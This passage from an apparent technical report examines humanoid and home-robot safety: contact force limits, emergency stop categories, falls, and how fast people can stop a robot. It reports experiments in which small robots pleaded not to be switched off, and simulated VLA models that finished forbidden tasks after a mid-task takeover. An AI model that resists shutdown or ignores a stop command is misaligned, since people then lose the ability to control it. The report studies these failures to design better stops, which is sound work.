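With the measured force and stiffness for the breastbone, the safe speed in the worked example falls from 0.58 to about 0.23 m/s. That is slightly below the 0.25 m/s limit that ISO 10218-2 sets for a robot's reduced-speed mode, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The drop from 0.58 m/s may be partly because the newer experiments measured the onset of pain, while the older force limits were meant to mark the onset of injury. But a designer who wants to avoid pain shouldn't assume that 0.58 m/s leaves a comfortable margin.

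Zanella and colleagues report that ISO nevertheless carried the old limits into the 2025 standard unchanged. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of these limits preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a study with 112 participants. A revision is under way. *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives June 2025 as the start of work on a new document on biomechanical thresholds.

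### Who and what the limits leave out

The current table gives no bump limit for the head or face. For a squeeze, it allows 130 N on the skull and 65 N on the face. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot reach anyone's head, and says that the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. This can work at a factory bench where adults stand in known positions, but it is harder in a home, where a toddler's face may be level with the hand of a robot clearing a coffee table.

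The pendulum tests suggest a safe speed of about 0.15 m/s for a robot near a person's head. This estimate uses the measured limit of 130 N, an assumed head mass of 4.5 kg and the same 12 kg robot. The forehead is about nine times as stiff as the breastbone, so the force rises much faster. The estimate applies only to an adult's forehead. The researchers did not strike the neck muscle because they considered it too dangerous, so they estimated its values from data on the jaw.

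Children and frail people are missing from the data. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men. A force that only annoys a healthy volunteer may fracture a rib in an 85-year-old with brittle bones.

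The formula can wrongly allow a higher speed for a child than for an adult. Suppose only 10 kg of a small child's body takes part in the collision. If we keep the adult force limit and stiffness, the speed it allows rises from 0.58 to 0.76 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. The recoil is itself dangerous, because at the moment of greatest force the child would be moving backward at about 0.41 m/s, compared with 0.13 m/s for the adult, and could fall against a table. DGUV requires that contact not knock the operator over, but the formula doesn't account for falls.

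Sharp objects need the pressure limit because the same force does more damage over a smaller area. For a bump to the breastbone, the limit is 240 N per square centimetre. If the robot holds a screwdriver with a 0.1 square centimetre tip, the acceptable force is only 24 N and the safe speed drops to 0.05 m/s. A knife has an even smaller contact area. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asks whether a weak robot is still acceptable if its job is to handle a knife, a question that applies to any kitchen robot. Hot objects need separate limits because a pan can burn someone at a force they would barely notice.

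A humanoid can also hit someone with many more parts of its body. DGUV says that measurements at a well-planned factory workstation can focus on a few contact situations, because the arm repeats known paths. A humanoid in a home may hit someone with a fist, elbow, knee or whatever it is carrying. If an assessor chose 30 points on the robot, pairing them with the 29 points on the human body would give 870 combinations to test, before considering different poses and speeds.

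The mass of the whole robot may also add to the force of a collision. If a humanoid with an effective mass of 60 kg walked into someone's chest, the maximum safe speed would be 0.36 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, still a slow walk, the force would be nearly 390 N, well above the current limit. The collision would be worse for a person with their back to a wall, because they couldn't step away.

Changing a robot's hands or tools also changes the calculation. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control the Apollo 2 humanoid with two different types of hand, as well as a fixed two-armed robot. Reichwein (2026) argues in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* that these three machines have different contact forces and pinch points, so little of a safety assessment for one applies to the others. Reichwein runs a company in this field and has an interest in the argument, but the physics supports it, because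 the calculation depends on both the robot's mass and its contact area. Even if an AI model works on a new body after a few hours of training, the contact measurements still have to be repeated.

ISO's standard excludes medical robots, robots that serve the public and consumer robots for the home, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. A home-robot maker can use the standard's limits, but has to justify applying numbers from healthy adults to the people in the house.

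### Softer and lighter machines

A soft cover spreads a blow over a larger area, which reduces the pressure, and acts as a second spring in front of the flesh, which reduces the force. In the original chest example, a cover with a stiffness of 10 N/mm would raise the safe speed from 0.58 to about 1.1 m/s. It would have to compress by 28 mm, so a thin layer of foam would flatten against the metal before it absorbed enough energy. DGUV warns that the measured pressure on a padded surface may be negligible while the force still overloads deeper tissue, so the force limit still applies.

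Reducing the robot's effective mass makes contact safer wherever it might hit someone. Cutting it from 12 to 4 kg would raise the safe speed for contact with the chest to 0.93 m/s. Designers can use lighter limbs and place heavy motors near the robot's body, but gearing also increases effective mass. If a motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, its rotating parts resist a push on the joint 10,000 times as strongly as they would without gears. Low-inertia drives use less gearing or lighter rotating parts, so a person can push the limb away more easily.

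The benefit of a lighter arm shrinks when the robot picks something up. Holding a 5 kg pot, the lighter arm has an effective mass of 9 kg and its safe speed falls to 0.65 m/s, even if the pot is blunt and cold. For the same reason, DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for robots whose safety depends on contact being harmless.

Software can also make contact slightly safer. If an arm has more joints than a task requires, software can choose a pose that puts less of the arm's mass behind a likely collision, Zanella and colleagues explain. Engineers can also program the motors to yield like a spring when someone pushes the arm. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) combines this with a speed limit from the contact formula. The limit is still necessary because a yielding arm has mass.

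A contact sensor may not stop a robot soon enough to reduce the peak force of a collision. In the chest example, the force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/k), or about 30 milliseconds, so a robot that needs 100 milliseconds to react starts braking long after the peak. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites experiments in which robots that detected a collision from their motor currents reacted too slowly to reduce the first peak much. The sensor can still end the push that follows, which matters most when a hand is stuck.

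Researchers have tried to detect contact faster by covering the arm in pressure-sensitive pads. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tested such a skin at four sensitivity settings, on a real robot and in simulation. The arm moved at 0.5 m/s, where the calculated force exceeds 280 N in some poses. After contact, it either stopped or moved away. Moving away could help if the robot has trapped someone, but the space behind it has to be free of other people.

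Some robots may be weak enough to need fewer safeguards. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 standard has a separate class for machines that pose no significant hazard by design. The trade magazine ELE Times gives the limits for this class as a mass under 10 kg, a speed under 250 mm/s and a force under 50 N. A small tabletop arm might qualify, but a humanoid that can lift a child or a full laundry basket will not.

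A robot that limits contact force by always assuming someone might be within reach has to move slowly even in an empty room. The 2024 framework describes a compromise in which the robot switches methods according to distance. It moves fast while everyone is far away, then slows to a speed at which contact is harmless as somebody approaches. Both methods produce a maximum speed that a controller can check many times a second, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) shows.

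## What happens when a robot that balances itself is told to stop?

Speed and separation monitoring requires a robot to hold its position after a stop. A walking humanoid can do this only while its motors, sensors and balance software keep working. Cutting the power, which makes most machines safe, makes a humanoid fall over. The evidence for this comes from machine standards, simulations and a few trials with a real humanoid, and it applies whether or not an AI agent controls the robot. A stop can also leave a task half done, and the evidence for that comes from AI agents tested only in simulation.

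### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once. The machine coasts to a halt, or mechanical brakes stop it.
- Category 1 uses the motors to brake, then cuts their power once the machine is still.
- Category 2 also uses the motors to brake, but leaves the power on.

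The industrial controls maker Schneider Electric calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop because the motors can no longer control the machine as it slows down. According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must override every other function and use category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again.

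The better way to stop can depend on what the machine is holding. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a cold mill holding metal sheet under high tension. A sudden loss of power leaves the sheet taut and liable to break, whereas a category 1 stop can release the tension gradually. In a fire, though, the magazine recommends category 0.

Both categories suit a factory arm bolted to the floor. Springs typically clamp its brakes shut unless electricity holds them open, so the joints lock when the power is cut. The arm then needs no software or sensors to stay safe, a state engineers call fail-passive. A protective stop may also use category 2, in which the motors stay on while a separate safety circuit checks that the arm isn't moving and cuts the power if it is. By default, ISO 10218-2 requires higher reliability from the protective stop than from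 the emergency stop, as IBF Solutions reports. People rely on the protective stop every day and keep the emergency stop as a backup.

Engineers can calculate how reliable such a stop is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design with an emergency stop button, a safety controller and two contactors, which are heavy switches that disconnect the motors. The whole chain is estimated to fail dangerously 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or once in about 136 million hours. The contactors account for only a fifth of that rate.

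### Why a humanoid cannot just switch off

A humanoid robot's usual safe state is standing, which it can't maintain if its power or balance software fails. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. They had a Unitree G1 carry small cubes between two workstations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain guarding the open side. When someone broke the curtain's row of light beams, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the G1's balance software brought it to a standing halt. The researchers could assess everything up to the command with established methods, but they had no failure rate for the balance software, and the robot's onboard computer was not safety-rated.

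The stop also doesn't fit any of the three categories well. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but category 1 ends with the power off, and the G1 would then collapse. If the power stays on, the stop looks like category 2, which is not allowed for an emergency stop. To meet category 1 without falling, a humanoid first has to reach a pose it can hold without power.

No published ISO standard settles what should happen when a self-balancing robot is told to stop. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, is still a committee draft. ISO's public summary says it covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include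 humanoids, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (ZDNet Korea, 2026) reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade body A3, has described falling on power loss as one of the new hazards the standard must address. ISO's summary does not specify a stop category or a maximum stopping time.

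### What a fall can do to a person

The energy available in a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass:

E = m g h

A 32 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor has about 220 joules of gravitational potential energy that it can release in a fall, and a 90 kg robot with its centre of mass at one metre has about 880 joules. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (91 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. By comparison, a person's chest absorbs about 1.6 joules when a 12 kg robot bumps it at the current force limit.

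These energies don't predict the injury, because a robot that falls beside someone may put all of its energy into the floor. If it does hit them, much depends on which part of the robot strikes which part of the body, and how fast. Suppose the robot topples like a stiff rod with its feet in place. When its head has dropped to a height y, the head is moving at

v = √(3g(L − y))

where L is the robot's height. The head of a 1.3-metre robot would hit the head of a child, one metre above the floor, at about 3 m/s. For a 1.8-metre robot the speed would be 4.9 m/s. A toppling rod strikes with a third of its mass at the tip, so the 32 kg robot has an effective mass of about 11 kg. The pendulum tests suggested a limit of about 0.15 m/s for a robot of similar mass near an adult's forehead. The smaller robot would be moving twenty times as fast.

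A robot that lands on somebody can also pin them down. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said in the Mint article that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". The 32 kg robot weighs about 310 newtons and the 90 kg robot about 880 newtons, while the limit for squeezing the chest is 140 newtons.

If the rod starts at rest with a five-degree lean, it takes a little over a second to reach the floor. An alert adult could step aside in that time, but a toddler or somebody in a wheelchair probably couldn't.

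### How often a standing stop works

Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds on the G1. When they interrupted its communication in four ways, three times each, it reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. The result is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of passing all twelve trials.

A harder stop isn't always safer, because braking too abruptly can topple the robot. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. In mid-step, it has to put the other foot down before it can stand still. In the simplest model of walking, that foot has to land a distance

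x = v √(h/g)

ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the speed at which the robot is moving. For a robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres, this distance is 13 cm at 0.5 m/s. China's new national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, recommend that as the top speed near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At 2.5 m/s the distance is 67 cm, which is about as long as the robot's leg. A robot that can't step that far needs several steps, and each one needs a clear patch of floor. A toy or a person's foot in the wrong place could turn the stop into a fall.

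A larger simulation showed a limit at about the same speed. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, 2026) trained a stopping controller for the G1 and started it from 179,650 poses and speeds based on recordings of human movement. It brought the robot to a stable stand in 96.4% of cases. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped between about 2 and 3 m/s. On a real G1, the stop failed in 28 of 30 attempts during the hardest of five motions, and in 5 of 90 during the three easiest. The researchers did not record the robot's pose in these trials, so they inferred the falls from their own prediction software's output.

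That software decides whether the robot can still stop and stay standing. One network estimates the chance of success, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stand only if both networks have given good readings five times in a row. Otherwise it switches to joint damping, in which the motors resist movement, and the robot sinks or falls to the floor. The software checks 50 times a second and uses readings it already has, so the check adds no delay.

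In a simulated test of 16,161 stops, 797 would have ended in a fall if the robot had always tried to stand. The software wrongly approved only 31 of these, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If every damped robot falls, the number of falls nearly triples, from 797 to 2,288. Using the software is therefore worthwhile only if a failed attempt to stand is at least about three times as harmful as a damped fall, and the study did not compare the two. The test included speeds of up to 3 m/s, so a slow home robot would probably face this choice less often.

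Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a safe-stoppable envelope, the set of states from which a fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable stand. They aim to keep the robot inside this envelope at all times, which may require it to walk or turn more slowly. Once stopped, the robot still needs power to stay standing with both feet on the ground.

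### Other ways to come to rest

The table compares several alternatives to standing still for a robot about 1.3 metres tall. The figures are rough estimates, except for the G1's stopping time.

| Response | Time needed | Clear space needed | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.3–1.0 s on a G1 | A step or more ahead | Balance software, sensors, legs, power |
| Widen the stance | About 1 s | A step to the side | The same |
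| Kneel or sit, then cut power | 2–3 s | About half a metre all round | The same, until it is down |
| Damp the joints | About 1 s | The robot's height in every direction | Motor drives |
| Brake a wheeled base | Under 0.5 s at walking pace | The braking distance | Brakes |
| Keep people out | None once the zone is empty | Stopping distance plus the robot's height | A fence, or sensors that detect people |

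Moving the feet from 30 to 60 cm apart would let a robot whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres high lean about 23 degrees sideways before tipping, instead of 12. The wider stance helps little against a push from the front or back, and the knees still need power.

Kneeling or sitting comes closest to a proper category 1 stop, because the robot can switch off once it is down. If the robot falls partway through, the fall is also less dangerous than one from standing. If the 90 kg robot lowers its centre of mass from one metre to half a metre before it tips over, the remaining fall releases about 440 joules instead of 880. The legs have to absorb the other 440 joules on the way down, so kneeling or sitting doesn't help if a leg has failed.

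Damping depends on fewer things working, because the motor drives only have to resist movement and don't need data on where the floor is or which way the robot is leaning. But it doesn't control where the robot lands. Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, claims a more controlled version for its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid, 4NE1. According to the Mint article, founder David Reger said the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Reger gave no test results, but if this works, people nearby would need much less room than they would beside a robot that topples at full length.

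Other manufacturers avoid legs. Dexmate, a San Francisco Bay Area company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin said "It will not fall." That is likely true when the robot is stationary, but hard braking could tip it. A base tips forward when its deceleration exceeds g × b / h, where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b at 0.3 metres and h at 0.4, the limit is 7.4 m/s². If holding a heavy box high up raises h to 0.9 metres, the limit falls to 3.3 m/s², about the deceleration of a robot that brakes from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds. The braking therefore has to take account of what the arms are carrying.

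Keeping people away works for any robot design, but takes up a lot of floor space. Ding and colleagues estimate that their G1 takes about 1.1 seconds to stop in the worst case after somebody crosses the light curtain. If the radio message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the system permits, their figures add up to nearly 1.3 seconds. In that time, a person walks 2.1 metres and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers up to 0.65 metres. The curtain would have to be about 2.7 metres from the robot, or 4 metres if the robot might fall toward the person. That is longer than the cell itself. A solid barrier, such as the Plexiglas cage around Agility's humanoids at a car-parts factory, saves space but prevents people from working beside the robots.

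Nathan Bivans, technology chief at the safety equipment company FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that robots should avoid most sudden stops by slowing down or changing route early. His company sells products for this, but the argument has a physical basis, since slower robots need shorter steps to stop. However, a system that accounts for the robot's balance, the floor's friction and the number of people nearby is much harder to assess than a switch. Such a system can reduce the number of emergency stops, but the robot still needs to respond reliably when one is triggered.

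### After the fall

Once a humanoid is on the floor, cutting its power can't make it fall any further. If the power stays on, its software may start a learned routine for getting up, as the G1 that hit a man in the nose seems to have done.

Many robots control each joint by calculating a motor torque from two terms:

τ = k (θ_target − θ) − d ω

The first term pulls the joint from its current angle θ toward a target angle, and the second resists its rotation speed ω. A stand-up routine changes the targets quickly to swing the limbs under the body. If a person's leg is in the way, the joint stays far from its target and the motor keeps pushing. Damping removes the first term, so the motors can slow a limb but not swing it.

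A stop command therefore has to disable the recovery routine as well as the task. In the Siemens cell, the robot may not move again after a stop until an operator has acknowledged the stop. A robot could also switch to damping automatically when it detects a fall. Long and colleagues use training signals that treat a G1 as unsafe when its base is less than 36 cm above the floor or its torso leans more than about 46 degrees. A home robot would need a more careful rule, because it could meet those conditions just by bending down for laundry. If the robot has landed on someone, switching off its motors leaves its full weight on that person, so rescuers need a way to move its limbs and lift it.

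### Stopping in the middle of a task

A robot that stays upright can still do harm with the object it is holding. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied this with OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that controls a simulated robot arm. They let the original model start a task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Then they handed control to a version trained not to do that task, either shortly after the gripper began to close or about halfway between that point and the end of the task.

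Some models that reliably refused to start a task finished it when they took over partway. One model had learned to return the arm to its starting position instead of turning on a stove. It never turned on the stove when it controlled the arm from the beginning, but did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and every midway takeover. The same training method kept the robot from putting a bottle on a rack, a perfect result if only completed tasks are counted, but the robot let the bottle fall in 65% of midway takeovers.

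Two other methods cut completion to about 12% on average by training the model to move away from its original actions. Completion fell because, in nearly every trial, the trained models sent commands at the limit of what the arm's controller accepts. One of these models could no longer do any of its permitted tasks.

The researchers' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation, takes recordings of the forbidden task and replaces the movement at every point with an instruction to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. The model learns these replacements together with the unchanged movements for its permitted tasks. The original model completed the forbidden task after takeover 99.7% of the time. The model trained with this method did so 1.3% of the time, had no recorded drops, and still succeeded at 93% to 97% of its permitted tasks.

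When the researchers trained the model to hold still only before the gripper closed, it finished at least 98% of the forbidden tasks after a takeover. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, it finished 0.6%. The other models seem to have failed because a model learns to stop only in the kinds of situations where it was trained to stop. A developer who tests refusals only at the start of a task will therefore miss the problem.

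The average is low, but the model did worse on one task. When it had to move a bowl from between a plate and a small dish, it still completed the task in 27.5% of midway takeovers. After the researchers doubled the observation time, this rose to 37.5%, and the gripper was still touching the bowl in only 32.5% of trials. The researchers also reported no drops, but they counted a drop only if an unsupported object ended up more than 10 cm lower than at takeover. They did not count a chocolate pudding that slipped out of the gripper into its basket.

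All of these trials took place in simulation, with one model and one training run for each forbidden task. The researchers chose only tasks where holding still worked, which they checked with a scripted hold, a simple program that commands no arm movement and keeps the grip unchanged. In the longer bowl trials, the scripted hold did better than the trained model because it never completed a forbidden task. Conventional code of this kind looks like the better choice for a stop that a person triggers. The training is more useful when nobody has pressed a button and the model has to detect that it shouldn't continue.

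### When holding still is wrong

In many household tasks, no single pose is always safe for a robot to stop in. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil shouldn't drop it, but holding it above a child is dangerous too. The best response may be to put the pan on the nearest clear, heatproof surface, which means continuing to move after someone has pressed stop. If the pan is burning the child, the robot has to pull away at once.

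If a robot is lifting a person out of bed when it is told to stop, locking its arms may be right for a few seconds, but it is wrong if the person is slipping or an arm is pressing on their throat. Lowering the person is safe only if the bed or a chair is still underneath. If the robot is holding a door half open, a spring could slam it on somebody's hand when the robot lets go, but holding on could block the way out of a burning room.

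The load also affects the robot's balance. If a 32 kg humanoid holds a 5 kg pot 40 cm in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 5 cm. On a foot 20 cm long, that is half the distance from the middle to the toe. Long and colleagues' prediction software does not use the positions of the arm joints, because leaving them out improved its predictions for unfamiliar movements. It therefore can't directly distinguish folded arms from arms stretched out with a pot. A controlled kneel, perhaps the best stop for an empty-handed humanoid, could spill the oil.

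Engineers can plan how a factory robot should stop. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that they define approved exit states for a robot that loses its permission to act, then withdraw permission at random points and compare what the robot does with the plan. They should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. This suits a robot with a known list of tasks. A home robot that accepts any spoken request has no such list, so its maker would need general rules, such as never releasing a hot object above a person. An AI model could choose the exit state during the task, but the stop would then depend on the same kind of software that a person may be trying to stop.

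## Can a person be sure of stopping the machine in time?

A person can usually stop a robot in time if it is moving slowly or is still far from anyone. If it is already walking toward somebody a few metres away, the person trying to stop it will often be too late, even when every part of the stopping system works. The evidence comes from standards for conventional machines, laboratory experiments with robots that an experimenter secretly controlled, a mathematical model, and one set of trials in which an AI model controlled a robot dog.

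### Six steps to a standstill

A person first has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach a control. The control then has to send its signal, and the machine has to respond to it and stop.

Suppose a robot is walking toward a child at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace. A parent needs 2.0 seconds for the first three steps: 0.8 to notice, 0.4 to decide and 0.8 to reach the button. The radio signal takes 0.1 seconds, and the robot brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.3 seconds. It travels

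1.4 × (2.0 + 0.1) + 1.4 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 2.94 + 0.21 ≈ 3.2 m

The robot hits the child if the child was less than 3.2 metres away when the danger began. The parent's two-second reaction time accounts for 2.8 metres of that distance. A radio link twice as fast would shorten the stopping distance by 7 centimetres, while a parent who reacted twice as fast would shorten it by 1.4 metres. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s would cut the distance to 1.1 metres. At the original speed, a sensor that triggered the same brakes within 0.1 seconds, without waiting for the parent, would cut it to 0.35 metres.

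Two seconds is also optimistic, because the parent may not be watching or have the button at hand. If they need ten seconds to fetch it from another room, the robot could travel more than 14 metres. Some movements end before a person can react. A kick lasts well under a second, so probably nobody could have stopped the one in Urumqi after it began.

Any of the six steps can also fail completely. If each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 74% of the time. The very low failure rate estimated for the Siemens emergency stop circuit covers only what happens after somebody presses the button.

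### Why the emergency stop is a back-up

For these reasons, safety engineers don't count on the emergency stop to prevent ordinary accidents. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, calls it a complementary protective measure and forbids designers to use it in place of other safeguards. An older edition (ISO, 1996) described it as a "backup measure (e.g. in case of failure)". A designer first has to limit speed and force, keep people at a distance or install sensors that stop the machine, and the emergency stop is for dangers that get past all of these safeguards.

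The 2015 standard requires that a single human action trigger the stop in every operating mode. The machine must then stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets the control, and the reset itself must not restart it. The stop must not create new hazards, and nobody should have to think through its effects before pressing the button.

Those last two requirements are hard to meet with a walking humanoid. A parent who knows that the robot may collapse when it loses power has to check whether the child is standing next to it, which takes time they don't have.

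### Noticing the danger

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, observers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. A home robot that works well for weeks gives its supervisor the same reason to look away, although neither case involved a robot of the kind discussed here.

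Remote supervisors may also have several machines to watch. Suppose one person looks at ten robots in turn for two seconds each. If a danger arises at a random moment, the supervisor will take about eight seconds on average just to look at the right screen. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels four metres in that time. An alarm can direct the supervisor's attention, but only if the robot has detected that something is wrong.

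### Hesitating over the switch

Even people who are paying attention may hesitate to switch a robot off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the puzzle game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38 cm tabletop robot with a movable face. The robot gave good or bad advice, in an agreeable or pushy manner. The participants knew that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, iCat begged them to leave it on.

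All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it was clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it was neither. Each group had only 8 to 11 members, and the researchers urge caution about the results.

A larger experiment found that some people refuse to switch a robot off. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities with the small humanoid robot Nao and answering its questions. The robot chatted and joked with half of them and kept strictly to the task with the other half. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, Nao pleaded with them not to and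 said it was scared.

| | Nao pleaded | Nao said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 42 |
| Left the robot on | 13 | 1 |
| Average hesitation of those who tried to switch it off | 10.0 s | 4.7 s |

People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds, when a robot that had kept to the task suddenly pleaded to stay on. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the robot. Some participants who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

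Adding these delays to the two seconds in the worked example would be a mistake, because the robots were small and harmless, the participants had a free choice or a mild instruction, and nobody had a reason to hurry. People would presumably act faster if a robot were about to hit a child. The delays matter more when people can't tell whether anything is wrong, for instance when a robot is moving oddly near a sleeping relative. A maker can avoid part of the problem by designing the robot not to plead.

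In the same experiment, 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt, and eight needed at least four. Eleven participants needed help from the experimenter. They had all seen the button shortly before, but a short press only made Nao give a status report, and they had to hold the button down to shut it off. An emergency stop that worked this way would fail many of its users.

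The way a robot stops also affects how people feel about stopping it. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while a robot arm moved as if it were following their work. The students then pressed a switch to turn the arm off. For half of them, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, while for the rest it slowly folded itself up before the power went off. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the collapse described it in negative terms such as "dying", compared with three of the 20 who saw the arm fold.

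The study measured how people interpreted the movement, not whether they hesitated or refused to switch the robot off. Its findings are still a reason to give a robot a gentle shutdown routine for everyday use, so that people don't learn to dread switching it off. The robot also needs a separate emergency control that stops it without folding the arm first.

### Reaching a control

The controls differ in who can use them and in how many parts between the person and the motors must work for the machine to stop. The table describes typical designs, and individual products vary.

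| Control | Who can reach it | What happens on lost link | Does the signal pass through the AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Anyone within arm's length of the robot | Nothing, because it needs no link | No, if it acts on the safety controller or motor power |
| Wireless button | The person carrying it, within radio range | The robot stops if it treats silence as a stop; otherwise the button is useless | No, if the receiver acts on the safety controller |
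| Hold-to-run switch | Only the person holding it | The robot should stop, as if they had let go | No, with the same wiring |
| Phone app | Someone with the right phone, unlocked | The robot may carry on | Sometimes; it usually passes through ordinary software |
| Spoken command | Anyone within earshot who knows the command | It fails if a data centre does the speech recognition | Often, unless a separate detector listens for a stop word |
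| Remote supervisor | Only the operator on duty | The operator loses both the picture and the control | It need not, but the network adds delay |

A stop button on the robot's body is the simplest and most reliable control, but the person may have to reach past moving arms to press it. A bystander may not recognise it, and a child or a wheelchair user can't reach it if it is between the shoulders of a tall humanoid. Makers also have to prevent accidental presses without obstructing deliberate ones. Under European Commission guidance on emergency stops, a protective collar must not make the button harder to reach, and a full collar is unacceptable in principle.

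A wireless button lets its owner stay clear of the robot, but somebody has to carry it, keep it charged and know which robot it controls. The 1996 edition of the ISO standard warned about detachable controls because people can confuse an active one with an inactive one. People in a household with two robots and two identical buttons could easily make the same mistake.

With a hold-to-run switch, the robot moves only while a person keeps the switch pressed. Many industrial versions have three positions and let the machine run only in the middle one, so it stops if the person lets go or clenches their hand in fright. This removes much of the delay in reaching a control. But someone has to hold the switch all the time. That suits an engineer testing a new movement, but not an owner who wants the robot to do the laundry while they are out.

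Stopping a robot with a phone app is slow because the user has to find the phone, unlock it and open the right screen. A spoken "stop" is quick and leaves the hands free, but it may fail in a noisy kitchen or when the speaker is a frightened child, and the same word on television could halt the robot by mistake. Both methods are useful additions to a physical button.

### Losing the link, or losing control of it

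If a radio stop control transmitted only when somebody pressed the button, the robot could not distinguish a broken link from an idle one. Engineers therefore have the control send a short message at regular intervals to show that the link still works. If no message arrives within a set time, the robot stops as if somebody had pressed the button.

At 1.4 m/s with the same brakes, a robot that waits half a second for a missing message before braking travels about 0.9 metres before it stops. If it waits only 50 milliseconds, it travels less than 0.3 metres, but brief interference will stop it repeatedly. An owner who gets tired of this may look for a way to switch the protection off.

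Stopping is a reasonable response to a lost connection for a wheeled robot in a corridor, but a delivery robot halfway across a road would do better to finish crossing at low speed using its own sensors. A walking humanoid has to keep its balance software running, and a drone needs an entirely different plan. The robot that thrashed on the floor in Beijing had lost its remote connection before it fell, so its maker evidently could not assume that losing the link would leave it in a safe state. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists communication network failure alongside power supply failure among the matters that a control system must address.

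Someone who hijacks the link to a robot could move it while people are nearby, block the owner's stop command or make the robot appear to be working normally. Even a false stop could injure someone if it makes a humanoid fall. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the logic that halts a robot among attackers' targets, and finds that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to robots' networks.

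An attacker can make the safety circuits in many robots fail at once. The failure rates engineers calculate for these circuits don't cover this risk, because they describe parts that wear out or break at random. A maker can require proof that each command comes from an authorised control, but the robot also needs a local stop that no network message can disable.

### A stop the AI cannot refuse

A stop wired to bypass the AI acts on the safety controller or the motor power, so it works whatever the model commands. When someone asks the AI to stop, the request becomes one more input to the model, along with its task and the camera images. The model may misinterpret the request, produce the wrong output, or respond only after finishing the current movement.

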